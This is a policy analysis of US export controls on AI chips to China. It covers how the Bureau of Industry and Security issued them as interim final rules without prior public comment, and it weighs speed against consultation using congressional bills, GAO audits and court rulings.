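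The group gave no comparable count for earlier years, so those figures do not show that the practice had become more common. GAO reported in 2012 that agencies had issued about 35 per cent of major rules and 44 per cent of other rules between 2003 and 2010 without a proposal. One of the group's main examples is also weaker than it looks. In April 2025 the Transportation Department repealed, without notice, a rule on measuring greenhouse gases from highway traffic that had drawn nearly 40,000 comments. But a federal court in Texas had struck down the rule a year earlier, so there was less left to discuss.

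The free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The week in regulations* (2026) reached a related conclusion from the opposite political direction. The institute normally wants fewer rules, and federal agencies issued 2,441 final rules in 2025, the fewest since counting began in the 1970s. But it objected that "informal regulating" had increased, citing tariffs, the government's stake in Intel and the government's use of special shareholder powers to veto a plant closure at US Steel. It called for Congress to play a larger role and for agencies to follow the rulemaking process strictly.

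Each group's complaint fits its interests. The trade associations warned in the same letter that the rules would cede market share to foreign competitors. The scientists' examples are mostly repeals of protections they support, and the institute's are interventions it would oppose under any procedure. A group's commitment to procedure is easier to judge when officials reach a result it wants without following that procedure. When BIS issued the remote access rule, again without a proposal, the chairman of the House committee on competition with China praised it in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), but he discussed only the rule's substance.

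The trade associations appear to have wanted more than delay. They named areas in which they thought working with the Biden administration had led to better-informed rules, including limits on American investment in Chinese technology, which also restrict business. The Treasury asked for information on those limits in August 2023, published a proposal in mid-2024 and issued the final rule that October, about fourteen months after it began. The limits involved national security and a subject close to that of the chip controls, so they are evidence against the claim that such rules can never wait for comment. Chip rules may still be unable to wait, since buyers could stockpile chips during a process that long.

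A self-interested objection can still be right, and a company that stands to lose sales has a reason to read a draft closely and find its mistakes. But because groups also protest about procedure out of self-interest, the number that do so is poor evidence of how widely people value procedure for its own sake.

### What Congress has done

The Remote Access Security Act offers the closest available comparison between Congress and BIS, because both took up the same gap in the law. The House passed an earlier version in September 2024, but the Senate did not pass it. Representative Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the new bill on 7 April 2025, and the Foreign Affairs Committee approved it two days later by 51 votes to 0. The full House passed it on 12 January 2026 by 369 to 22. Senator Dave McCormick introduced a Senate version in December 2025. It went to the Banking Committee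 and had not come to a vote by early December 2026. BIS issued its own rule on 16 November 2026, nineteen months after Lawler introduced the bill.

The committee's two days suggest that members had little trouble understanding the subject, so the delay came from elsewhere in the process. The comparison also does not show that BIS is quick. BIS had held since 2009 that cloud services were not exports, and it could have issued a rule like that of November 2026 at any time in the intervening years. The exemption from notice and comment shortens the last stage of rulemaking but does not make officials start the process.

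The bill would also have settled less than its supporters' speeches suggested. The *Remote Access Security Act*, as passed by the U.S. House of Representatives, would have given BIS the power to regulate remote access and let it choose the thresholds. The Commerce Department would have had to keep two committees informed of planned rules, including their likely effect on the economy, but the bill stated that the department did not need their approval. The bill also left ECRA's exemption from the APA in place, so BIS could still have written the rules without first publishing a proposal.

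The House debate did little to fill that gap. It took place under a procedure that bars amendments and lasted almost 14 minutes, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *HR 2683 Passes in House* (2026). The *Congressional Record* for that day (2026) shows four members speaking, all in favour. None of the 22 members who voted against the bill, all Republicans, explained why on the floor. One speaker, Representative Gabe Amo, said that President Trump had rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, but at that point BIS had only announced that it would not enforce the rule.

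Other chip bills have met more resistance. The GAIN AI Act would have made chipmakers serve American customers before selling advanced chips to China. The Senate passed it in October 2025 as part of the annual defence authorisation bill. Members attach other measures to that bill because Congress has passed it every year for more than half a century. Khawam reports that negotiators dropped the GAIN AI Act from the final text after lobbying by the White House and Nvidia. The final law did include limits on investment in Chinese technology, which Senator John Cornyn had championed.

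The AI OVERWATCH Act comes closer to what the legislative version requires. The text that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in January 2026 would ban sales to China of chips more powerful than the H200, such as Nvidia's Blackwell line. For the H200 and less powerful chips, the Commerce Department would have to notify Congress at least 30 days before approving a licence, and Congress could block the sale by joint resolution. The procedure comes from the law on arms sales, under which members have introduced about 300 resolutions and never stopped a sale, largely because the president can veto the resolutions. Khawam argues that notification is still useful because it makes decisions public while people can still object.

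By December 2026 the bill was part of the negotiations over the new defence authorisation, along with the Chip Security Act, which would require companies to track chips sold abroad, and the MATCH Act, which would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment. Hamza Faisal (2026) reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* on 4 December that Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose consent was needed, had agreed to include all three in the defence bill. Negotiators had shortened the Blackwell ban from at least two years to at least 18 months. The defence bill had not yet become law.

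| Measure | Position on 5 December 2026 | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Remote Access Security Act | House passed it in January 2026; no Senate vote | 9 months from introduction to the House vote, then almost 11 months without a Senate vote |
| GAIN AI Act | Senate passed it in October 2025; negotiators dropped it that December | 2 months from Senate passage to defeat |
| AI OVERWATCH Act | House committee approved it in January 2026; leaders agreed to add it to the defence bill | More than 10 months since the committee vote |
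| Chip Security Act and MATCH Act | House committee approved versions of both; leaders agreed to add them to the defence bill | At least 4 months since committee approval |
| Limits on investment in Chinese technology | Law since December 2025 | More than 4 years since Cornyn first proposed such limits |

Passing a measure through the defence bill does not guarantee much public debate. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026) records that six of the seven Senate subcommittees, and then the full Armed Services Committee, worked on this year's bill in closed session. In July the Senate voted against beginning debate on it. Leaders had not yet released the final text when Scott gave his consent. BIS published its November rule before exporters could read the text Congress was about to enact.

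The chip bills received scrutiny that BIS's rules had not. House committee members debated and amended them in public, and companies and advocacy groups lobbied openly on both sides. Hearings can also produce evidence that a comment docket would not, such as admissions a company has little reason to volunteer in writing. On 3 December Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged in testimony to Scott's committee that computers containing its chips were reaching China illegally, as Mollman (2026) reported in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*.

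A more serious problem with the legislative version is that statutes are hard to correct. In 1998, worried about technology reaching China, Congress classed commercial satellites as weapons and moved control of their export from Commerce to the State Department. Manufacturers blamed the change for lost foreign sales, but Congress did not return the decision to the president until the defence act for 2013. The AI OVERWATCH Act, as the House committee approved it, would freeze its technical thresholds for at least two years after the administration submitted a national AI strategy. After that, changing them would require agreement between agencies, consultation with Congress and a finding that the change would not harm national security. By contrast, BIS took twelve months to replace its faulty 2022 measure of chip performance, which it had set by rule.

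## Speed and expertise, tested on the AI chip rules

BIS issued its four main rounds of controls on Chinese access to AI chips as interim final rules between October 2022 and November 2026. In the year before BIS replaced its faulty 2022 measure, Nvidia lawfully sold Chinese companies chips that it had altered to fall outside the limits. Defenders of fast rulemaking can cite this as evidence that companies adapt quickly to new rules. Critics can reply that outside engineers might have spotted the weakness if BIS had published a draft first.

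### October 2022: two conditions

BIS released the first rule on 7 October 2022, and the limits on chips took effect on 21 October. A chip needed a licence for China only if it met two conditions. Its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, had to be at least 4,800. It also had to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. BIS included connection speed because developers train large AI models on thousands of chips that must constantly pass results to one another.

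Nvidia's A100, then a standard chip for AI training, scored 4,992 and had a connection speed of exactly 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia cut the connection speed to 400, kept the calculating speed the same and sold the result in China as the A800. By early November 2022 the company had confirmed that the A800 was in production. It later made the same change to the faster H100 and called that version the H800.

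Nvidia learned the structure of the test six weeks before the public did. The company told investors at the time that the letter it received from BIS in late August covered the A100, the H100 and any future chip that matched the A100 in both peak performance and chip-to-chip speed.

The weakness mattered in practice. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported in December 2024 that it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800 chips. V3 performed close to leading American models.

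A comment period might have exposed the problem. Any engineer could have seen that a chip meeting only one of the two conditions would escape control, and academics or rival chipmakers could have tested how much training suffered from slower connections. But Nvidia, which knew the most about this, had a commercial reason to stay quiet. A comment period could also have given buyers time to stockpile chipmaking equipment, which the same rule restricted.

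### October 2023: total processing performance and density

BIS announced the replacement test on 17 October 2023 in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), and most of it took effect on 17 November. The new test dropped connection speed and used two numbers:

- **Total processing performance (TPP)** is the chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the operation, at whichever bit length gives the highest result. The H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800.
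- **Performance density** is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. It stops a buyer from getting around the TPP limit with many small, efficient chips.

A data-centre chip needed a licence if its TPP reached 4,800, or if its TPP reached 1,600 and its density 5.92. Below those limits, companies could sell a band of less powerful chips to China only after notifying BIS. That band began at a TPP of 2,400 for chips of moderate density and 1,600 for denser ones.

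| Nvidia chip | TPP | Connection speed (gigabytes per second) | Performance density | Above the 2022 limits? | Above the main 2023 limits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | No | Yes |
| H100 | 15,824 | 900 | 19.4 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 15,824 | 400 | 19.4 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | No | No |

Nvidia designed the H20 after the 2023 rule came out. Its TPP was 32 points below the start of the notification band, and its density was also just low enough. It calculated at about 15 per cent of the H100's speed but had faster memory, which matters greatly for running a trained model and which neither TPP nor density measures. In April 2025, BIS sent Nvidia a letter requiring a licence for the H20. The letter set limits on memory speed and on connection speed, which BIS had stopped using as a criterion in 2023.

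The second redesign is harder to blame on the lack of a comment period. BIS had a year of public comments on the first rule before it wrote the second, and had worked with its technical advisory committee. Any numerical limit gives manufacturers a reason to build just below it. The H20 was also much weaker for training than the H800, so the 2023 limits achieved much of what BIS intended.

### December 2024: memory, and a quick correction

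On 2 December 2024 BIS restricted sales to China of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that manufacturers stack beside the processor in an AI chip. The restriction applied to memory that moves more than 2 gigabytes per second for each square millimetre of its area. BIS also restricted sales of 24 types of chipmaking equipment. The rule took effect that day, but companies had until 31 December to comply with some parts, including the memory restriction.

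This rule runs to more than 46,000 words. The Bureau of Industry and Security amended and clarified it in mid-January 2025, about six weeks after issuing it and before the comment period had closed. The bureau had also had to correct its 2023 rules, and in April 2024 it published a further interim final rule to fix what it called "inadvertent errors" in them.

Only some of these revisions count against the agency. BIS added memory limits in 2024 in response to changing technology, as an expert agency should. The inadvertent errors it had to correct do count against it, because exporters had to comply with the mistakes in the meantime. Companies' lawyers read these rules line by line within days of publication and could have done the same with a draft. Even a two-week comment period would probably have caught some of the errors, though it would also have given buyers two weeks to place orders.

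### November 2026: the remote access rule

For data centres, the remote access rule requires a licence when a supplier knows that the centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Under the export regulations, "knowledge" includes being aware that something is highly probable.

Morrison Foerster points out that the duty continues after the sale. If a data centre buys chips for a permitted purpose and later rents too much capacity to Chinese companies, that change of use also needs a licence, even if the chips' current holder took no part in the original sale. BIS also removed the usual exemption for foreign-made products containing only a small share of American parts.

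Computing power counts as significant above 12,000,000 units of aggregate TPP. That is about 758 Nvidia H100s, which have a TPP of 15,824 each. Nvidia usually sells H100s in servers of eight, so the limit is roughly 95 servers, which draw about a megawatt of electricity. For Nvidia's newer B200, with a TPP of about 40,000, the limit is about 300 chips.

DeepSeek used about 2.8 million chip-hours for the final training run of V3. A company renting 758 chips with the same calculating speed would need about five months to reach that total. A Chinese developer could therefore still train a model of that class on a permitted amount of rented capacity, but training one near the size of today's leading models would take much longer.

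The aggregation rules are meant to prevent operators from splitting capacity between sites. Data centres count as one if they are networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. Morrison Foerster describes the limit as applying to computing power for "companies" headquartered in the listed countries, while the Wiley alert, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, refers to "an entity". These descriptions leave unclear whether an operator with ten small Chinese customers must add their computing power together.

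BIS also began requiring licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the customer is. Stan (2026) reports in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that BIS called the risk of diversion there "higher-than-normal". Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they report monthly. Stan adds that BIS exempted the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies, so a Chinese firm can still rent chips abroad to choose which videos its users see.

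Different parts of the rule have different deadlines:

| Provision | Date |
|---|---|
| Licences for new shipments | 19 November 2026 |
| End of the exemption for qualifying shipments already on their way | 21 December 2026 |
| End of the public comment period | 19 January 2027 |
| Deadline for data centres already serving Chinese companies above the limit to obtain a licence | 17 February 2027 |

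BIS gave existing data centres 90 days, a month longer than the comment period. It could have proposed that provision, taken comments for 60 days and still had 30 days to issue a final rule by the same deadline. That would have been a very tight schedule, but BIS had already accepted that Chinese customers could keep using those chips until February.

Consultation would also have let companies dispute BIS's claims in the rule about the legal status of earlier data centres that Chinese companies used remotely, which Morrison Foerster calls "significant but contestable assertions". Operators had built businesses on BIS's 2009 opinion that cloud computing was outside its rules.

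### Did buyers stockpile before the rules?

How much harm a comment period does depends largely on what buyers would do during it. Japan, by comparison, consulted before restricting exports. It published draft controls on 23 types of chipmaking equipment on 31 March 2023, took comments for about a month, and put the controls into force on 23 July. The Netherlands announced its own controls on 30 June, to take effect on 1 September.

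Chinese imports of chipmaking equipment reached almost $5 billion in June and July 2023, about 70 per cent more than a year earlier, according to customs data that the *Financial Times* reported. China's share of machine sales at ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits on chips, rose from 8 per cent in the first quarter of 2023 to 46 per cent in the third.

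These figures fit the stockpiling argument, but they don't isolate the effect of advance notice. ASML said it was filling older Chinese orders because customers elsewhere had postponed theirs. Many of the machines were also older types that the new controls did not cover, although Chinese factories may have bought them because they feared later controls would cover them.

Chip orders provide more direct evidence. In August 2023 the *Financial Times* reported that four Chinese internet companies, including Alibaba and ByteDance, had ordered $5 billion of Nvidia chips, with about $1 billion to be delivered that year and $4 billion in 2024, partly because they expected tighter American rules. BIS issued the October rule with 30 days' notice, but on 23 October the government told Nvidia that the licence requirement applied immediately to its main data-centre chips.

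That case allows a rough estimate of how many chips a comment period would have let through. If Nvidia had delivered the $4 billion of chips evenly through 2024, each month of delay would have let through about $330 million worth, or some 33,000 chips at the A800's price of around $10,000. That is many times the number DeepSeek used for V3, though DeepSeek used the faster H800. The true figure could be lower, because Nvidia could not meet worldwide demand at the time, or higher if it had rushed its Chinese deliveries.

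Buyers could start stockpiling without a formal proposal. Newspapers reported in June 2023 that tighter rules were coming. In October 2023, the trade-law note *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips* said to expect further updates at least once a year. In August 2024, four months before BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory, Reuters reported that Huawei, Baidu and other Chinese companies were stockpiling supplies from Samsung.

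Something similar happened with the remote access rule. By late August 2026, The Information's *Trump Administration Working on AI Rule to Curb China’s Remote Access* had disclosed the plan, and Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers* reported that officials might share a draft with industry as early as September. Chinese customers therefore had nearly twelve weeks' warning, longer than a 60-day comment period, but neither they nor most of the exporters who would have to comply had the exact limits and dates.

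Trade data for 2026 show large flows of AI hardware but not a rush ahead of the rule. In *No Red Flags*, an article for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) compared Taiwan's recorded exports to China with China's recorded imports from Taiwan. China reported 75 times more by value. Part of the gap arises because China records where a product was made, while Taiwan records where it shipped the product. But servers that reached China through Malaysia and Indonesia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 in value, which the researchers consider too high for ordinary servers. They put the trade visible in public statistics at $11 billion or more in 2026.

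It is reasonable to infer that many of these were AI servers. But the imports would show stockpiling only if they jumped between the August reports and November. A high average price for the year could just reflect more expensive machines. Many of these shipments were probably already illegal, so a comment period on a new rule would not have made them lawful.

The effect after publication is clearer. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told its manufacturers to halt AI server shipments to the four Southeast Asian countries and that banks put related loans on hold. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a summary of the same article, puts the AI cloud business that companies have delayed or cancelled since the rule at $12.58 billion. Some buyers would probably have completed those deals if BIS had only proposed the rule, but others might have paused anyway, because banks dislike financing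 business that may soon need a licence.

### Who supplied the expertise

TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* explains that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) usually drafts a chip rule and then sends it to the State Department, the Treasury and the National Security Council (NSC) for comment. BIS acknowledged that the Treasury and the NSC did the drafting themselves in November 2026. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, called this unprecedented. He concluded that the Commerce Department had resisted the rule until the White House forced it to publish.

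BIS may still have contributed more than its announcement suggests. Four days before the release, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported that Commerce was finishing the rule. The rule's text relies on BIS's technical categories, including TPP, and someone familiar with them must have helped. The Treasury also has relevant knowledge, because its financial sanctions and its limits on American investment in Chinese technology require officials to trace who owns a company, as the new rule does.

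Even so, the change of drafters weakens the defence based on the agency's expertise. If BIS did not write the rule, its technical staff and advisory committees give us less reason to trust the 12,000,000 limit or the definition of linked data centres. Unless specialists at the Treasury or the Council tested those provisions, or BIS engineers reviewed them, public comment would have been the most obvious way to check them.

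Presidential direction fits better with the defence based on elections, but that defence is about the authority to choose a policy and gives no reason to think 12,000,000 was the right number.

### Why the gap stayed open

Renting chips abroad became valuable to Chinese companies once BIS restricted their chip purchases in October 2022. BIS closed this rental gap about 1,500 days later, and a 60-day comment period would have been 4 per cent of that time.

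BIS could have acted at any point in that time, and lack of awareness does not explain the delay. Commerce had already proposed a rule on foreign customers of American cloud companies in January 2024. In May 2026 BIS issued its guidance on Chinese companies' sites abroad, in what Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026), of the law firm Holland & Knight, called a "rare weekend release". The guidance covered shipments to the Chinese companies but did not stop them from renting chips owned by others.

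Ordinary causes explain part of the delay. BIS abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule in 2025 and needed time to replace it. The rule would have limited the number of advanced chips in many of the countries where Chinese companies rent them. BIS's opinions also made it legally awkward to treat cloud services as exports, and the House was working on a bill to change the law.

There was also a policy dispute over Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips for data centres in Southeast Asia and rented capacity to Chinese technology companies. US officials suspect it of passing chips to China as well. Curi and Caputo (2026) reported in *Inside Bessent's Situation Room confrontation with Lutnick over China chip security* that White House and intelligence officials had pressed Commerce since autumn 2025 to put Megaspeed on the Entity List, BIS's list of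 foreign companies that need a licence to receive American goods. Their sources said that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick feared escalating the trade war. The sources also said that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had confronted Lutnick about the matter, which Commerce denied.

Bessent made a similar complaint in public on 13 November, saying that his own department and three others had for months favoured listing Megaspeed but that Commerce "has the pen" (Catalini and Rugaber, 2026, *Bessent blames Lutnick's Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chips to China*). Megaspeed told reporters that it takes its obligations under export law "extremely seriously". Bessent and Lutnick are rivals, so neither is a neutral witness. But Curi and Caputo checked the Federal Register and found that Commerce had added no company to the list in more than a year.

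Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November over an affair with a former Megaspeed executive, though he had returned to the job by early December. BIS released the remote access rule four days after he resigned. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, described the rule as the first policy response to the scandal. Officials had been working on it since at least August, so it did not originate with the scandal, but the scandal may well have ended the argument over publishing it.

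Defenders of fast action can accept all this and still argue that speed matters once an agency decides to act, because that is when it alerts its targets. The history of the gap is consistent with their argument, but it also shows that the exemption did little to overcome disagreement inside the government.

### Two proposals that stalled

BIS has sometimes published AI-related rules as proposals open to comment. In January 2024 it proposed requiring American cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers and to report when a foreign customer trained a large AI model that could help in cyberattacks. Comments closed on 29 April. In September 2024 it proposed requiring quarterly reports from companies developing the most powerful models, with comments due by 11 October. The requirement would have applied to anyone planning a training run of more than 10²⁶ calculations, a total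 that would take 758 H100s at full speed more than four years to reach.

BIS had finalised neither rule when the Biden administration ended in January 2025, and both then stalled. Meanwhile, BIS had put its chip controls into force as interim final rules. Two cases are too few to show that prior comment stops rules from being finalised, and these two differed from the chip rules in more than procedure.

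First, BIS could not have used ECRA's exemption for the cloud or reporting proposals, because it based them on other laws. The cloud proposal relied on the 1977 emergency powers law, and the reporting proposal on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on industrial mobilisation that requires at least 30 days for comment. Both proposals would also have put new duties on American companies at home, whereas the chip rules mainly restrict sales abroad.

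Politics is another explanation. The reporting proposal carried out an order on AI that President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked on his first day back in office. Politics explains less about the cloud proposal, which began with an order Trump signed in January 2021. Commerce took three years to turn that order into a draft, so much of the delay came before the comment period. Agencies may also choose to propose the rules they consider least urgent, which are the most likely to stall under any procedure.

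Other BIS rules don't fit the pattern. BIS asked for information on internet-connected vehicles in March 2024, proposed in September to ban certain Chinese and Russian technology in them, and published the final rule in January 2025, less than four months after the proposal. The AI Diffusion Rule skipped the proposal stage and still failed. Skipping that stage is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a rule to succeed. Working out how much difference procedure makes would require comparing many more rules, matched for legal basis, urgency and time left before an election.

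The 2024 cloud proposal might have been useful even after the remote access rule. Nanos and colleagues note that Chinese companies may still lawfully build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. The November rule applies to chips that leave the country or change hands overseas. The proposal would at least have made American cloud providers find out who their foreign customers were.

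## Does comment after the fact change anything?

The cloud and reporting proposals of 2024 stalled and left no binding rule behind. An agency avoids that risk with an interim final rule, because it can act at once, take comments while the rule is in force and correct its mistakes in a later final rule. Commenters can also report the rule's effects instead of having to predict them from a draft. For example, a month after the October 2022 chip rule came out, Nvidia had redesigned its chips to escape the limits, which an engineer reading a draft could only have predicted.

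The compromise works only if the agency invites comments, answers them and is willing to change the rule. Agencies now nearly always invite comments on major interim rules, but they are much less consistent about answering them or being willing to change the rules.

### The legal argument

The Supreme Court gave the compromise its main legal support in *Little Sisters of the Poor v. Pennsylvania* (2020). Federal rules under the 2010 health care law required most employers' health plans to cover contraception. In October 2017 three departments issued interim final rules that let many more employers opt out on religious or moral grounds. They then took comments and, in November 2018, issued final rules with only minor changes. Pennsylvania and New Jersey sued, and an appeals court held that the departments had broken the APA by not proposing the rules first and by failing to show an open mind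 when they read the comments.

The Supreme Court disagreed on both points. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2020), the Court held that the document's title did not matter, because the interim rules "contained all of the elements of a notice of proposed rulemaking". The Court added that, even if the APA did require the usual title, the departments' mistake had caused no harm that would justify striking down the final rules. According to the summary that FindLaw reproduces, the Court also held that the "open-mindedness" test "has no basis in the APA". The departments had given notice, taken comments, explained their decision and waited 30 days, which was all the APA required. The justices did not decide whether the departments had good cause to skip the proposal.

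The reasoning on open minds is hard to fault, because a judge cannot tell from a short list of changes whether officials listened. They may have read every objection and found none persuasive. But the decision also makes it less risky for an agency to skip the proposal stage. A court may still strike down an interim rule issued without good cause, but the agency can save the policy by finalising the rule first. People have to comply with the interim rule in the meantime.

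Commenters keep one important protection, because a court can still review whether the final rule is reasonable. In August 2025 a federal judge in Pennsylvania struck down the contraception exemptions as arbitrary.

The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, returned to the subject in December 2024, partly because of the Supreme Court's decision. ACUS's *Public Engagement in Agency Rulemaking Under the Good Cause Exemption* (2024) contains its advice. When an agency has good cause to issue an interim final rule, it should:

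- invite comments for at least 30 days, and usually 60 for a major rule, on its claim of good cause as well as on the rule;
- give the rule's expiry date, if it has one;
- publish a new final rule that answers all significant comments and confirms, changes or withdraws the interim one, as quickly as its resources allow;
- disclose private contacts during any further consultation, as it would after a proposal.

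ACUS also suggested that agencies consult informally before invoking good cause, for example through listening sessions, since some consultation may still be appropriate when an agency has grounds to skip a comment period. These recommendations are not binding. In 1995, ACUS had recommended that agencies publish replies to comments on interim rules, and GAO found in 2012 that they still did not always do so.

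An agency that takes comments on a proposal must answer the significant ones. For decades, as the legal scholar Levin (2025) explains, judges treated that duty as part of deciding whether a rule was arbitrary, but in 2015 the Supreme Court described it as part of the comment procedure itself. The duty doesn't bind BIS on either view, because ECRA exempts BIS from both the APA's comment procedure and its review for arbitrariness. For the same reason, finalising an interim rule gives BIS no legal protection.

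### What the GAO audits counted

GAO has examined rules issued without a proposal in two large studies. The first, from December 2012, used a random sample for 2003 to 2006 and every major rule from 2007 to 2010. GAO published the second in August 2026, after searching government databases for every major interim or direct final rule from three presidential terms.

| | GAO, 2012 | GAO, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
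| Period | 2003 to 2010 | January 2013 to January 2025 |
| Rules counted | All major rules without a proposal, whatever their label | Only major interim final and direct final rules without a proposal |
| Share of major rules | About 35 per cent of 568 | 128 of 1,177, or 11 per cent |
| Agency invited comments | 77 of the 123 examined in detail | 115 of 116 interim rules |
| Later rule followed | 51 of those 77 | 52 of the 116 |

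The earlier sample in the table covers more kinds of rules than the later one, so the table doesn't show that agencies now skip proposals a third as often as they used to. In the earlier sample, agencies used 109 different terms for rules without a proposal, and only 47 per cent of the major ones were interim rules. Others were ordinary final rules or notices, such as an announcement of what Medicare patients must pay. GAO left such documents out of the later study, along with government-wide purchasing rules.

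A fairer comparison uses interim rules alone. They made up about 16 per cent of major rules in the earlier period (47 per cent of 35 per cent) and 10 per cent in the later one. The 35 per cent figure has a margin of error of seven percentage points either way, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no sign that agencies had come to rely more on interim rules for major policies.

The change in method also exaggerates the rise in invitations to comment, which GAO puts at 63 per cent in the earlier period and 99 per cent in the later one. The later study covered interim final rules, to which agencies normally attach an invitation. The 2012 group also included 35 rules whose content Congress had fixed, so comments could have changed little in them.

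### How often agencies answered and revised

GAO's 2012 study has the better evidence on revision. Of the 77 rules on which agencies had discretion and invited comments, they issued a follow-up rule for 51 and changed the text of 31, most often because of the comments. One of the 31 was a September 2009 rule on screening air cargo. After objections, the Department of Homeland Security removed two of its provisions in August 2011, which reduced the cost of complying. The original rule had been in place for almost two years by then.

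The other 26 rules all had large economic effects, and at least 15 had drawn comments, but agencies had published neither a follow-up nor a reply for any of them by the end of June 2012. One of them defined a "pre-existing condition" for the 2010 health care law, and the 4,627 people and groups who commented received no published answer. Some of the rules dated from 2010, so a reply may have come after GAO stopped looking.

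GAO recommended that the White House budget office encourage agencies to respond to comments. The office replied in 2012 that general guidance would bring no substantial benefit. According to GAO's record, the office now agrees that agencies should respond but has issued no guidance, and the recommendation remains open.

In the 2026 study, 109 of the 115 interim rules that invited comments received some, from a single comment to more than 120,000. Agencies later issued final rules for 52 of the 116 interim rules and discussed the comments in 49 of those final rules. They never issued a final rule for the other 64. GAO did not count how many final rules differed from the interim versions, but it gives one example. The Department of Education issued an interim rule in November 2019 on cancelling the student loans of people with permanent disabilities, and changed it in August 2021 in response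 to comments.

Neglect does not explain all 64 unfinished rules. Agencies issue more interim rules in crises. In *Skipping Notice and Comment Over Time*, Stanley counted an average of 39 a year from 2006 to 2008 and 71 a year from 2009 to 2011, after the financial crisis. Many such rules govern temporary spending. Thirty of the rules in GAO's later study set terms for pandemic loans to small businesses. That programme closed to new applicants in 2021, so few people would have gained from final versions. But even if all 30 were among the unfinished rules, agencies would still have left 34 of the other 86 (40 per cent) unfinished.

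Dan Bosch's *Interim Final Rules* (2020), written for the American Action Forum, a centre-right policy institute, found a similar pattern over a longer period. Bosch used identification numbers to check whether agencies had later sent the White House a replacement for each interim rule it had reviewed as significant since late 1993. Agencies had sent no replacement for 852 of the 1,392 rules, or 61 per cent. The share was 49 per cent for rules issued under President George W. Bush and 88 per cent for those issued under President Trump's first administration, but Bosch was writing in that administration's last weeks, when many of its rules were new.

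Bosch also found that older rules were generally no more likely to have a replacement than newer ones, so delay alone does not explain the missing replacements. His method misses any final rule that the agency issued under a different number or that the White House did not review. It errs in the other direction by counting a second interim rule as a replacement, so some of the rules it counts as replaced were still interim.

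He proposed that interim rules expire after a fixed period, such as three years, unless the agency finalises them. With chip controls, unlike loan rules, a missed deadline would let Chinese buyers lawfully order the restricted chips until BIS acted. That risk might push BIS to finish on time.

The Union of Concerned Scientists began its count on 20 January 2025, the day GAO's period ended. By the end of July, six agencies had bypassed the ordinary procedure for 182 rules, and they took no comments on more than half of them, even afterwards. The group also found 12 direct final rules that agencies delayed after receiving adverse comments. Agencies are supposed to withdraw such rules, but at the time of the count they had not changed or repealed any of them because of the comments.

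The group's most prominent example is a February 2025 interim rule in which the White House's environmental council rescinded its regulations on studying the environmental effects of federal projects. The rule drew more than 108,000 comments. Before the council had answered them, four departments relied on the change to issue their own interim rules, which drew roughly 164,000 more. The council replied in January 2026 and adopted its rule unchanged. Six months was too short to judge whether agencies would reply, but the episode shows that other decisions can come to depend on an interim rule before anyone has addressed the objections.

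### Rules that began as proposals

Agencies might treat comments on ordinary proposals no better than comments after the fact. In *Only One-Third of Proposed Regulatory Obligations Survive to the Final Rule* (2026), the law professor Andrew Leahey measured how much proposals change. He used software to extract individual commands from federal rules, such as a requirement that an operator inspect equipment, and matched the proposed and final versions of 954 rules.

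Only 32 per cent of the proposed commands appeared in the final rule in recognisable form. Agencies dropped about 13,700, kept about 2,050 with changes, and added about 6,700 that had no counterpart in the proposal. The survival rate was 57 per cent at the Treasury and 19 per cent at the Interior Department. Leahey concludes that the procedure works more like a filter than line-by-line editing.

If that is right, it matters a good deal for interim rules, because companies have already paid to comply with a command by the time the agency drops it, whereas nobody has had to obey a command dropped from a proposal. At Leahey's average rate, an agency that proposed 100 commands would drop or substantially rewrite 68 before any took effect. If it had issued the same text as an interim rule, all 100 would have applied in the meantime.

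Leahey measured wording, so a command that the agency thoroughly rewrote counts as lost even if its meaning stayed the same. His data also cannot separate the effect of comments from other causes, such as a new administration or a White House review. Agencies may also propose provisions they expect to drop, and would draft more cautiously if the text took effect at once. His figures cover only rules that began as proposals. They cannot be compared with GAO's count of 31 revised rules out of 77, because GAO counted a rule as changed if any of its text changed. A direct test would apply Leahey's method to interim rules and their final versions.

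### Comments on the chip rules

The list of interim rules that GAO published in 2026 includes none from BIS. The Commerce Department's only entry concerns Atlantic scallop fishing. GAO used a White House database to decide which rules were major, and the chip rules presumably did not appear there as major interim rules. The record of the chip rules therefore has to come from BIS's own documents and from the lawyers who track those rules.

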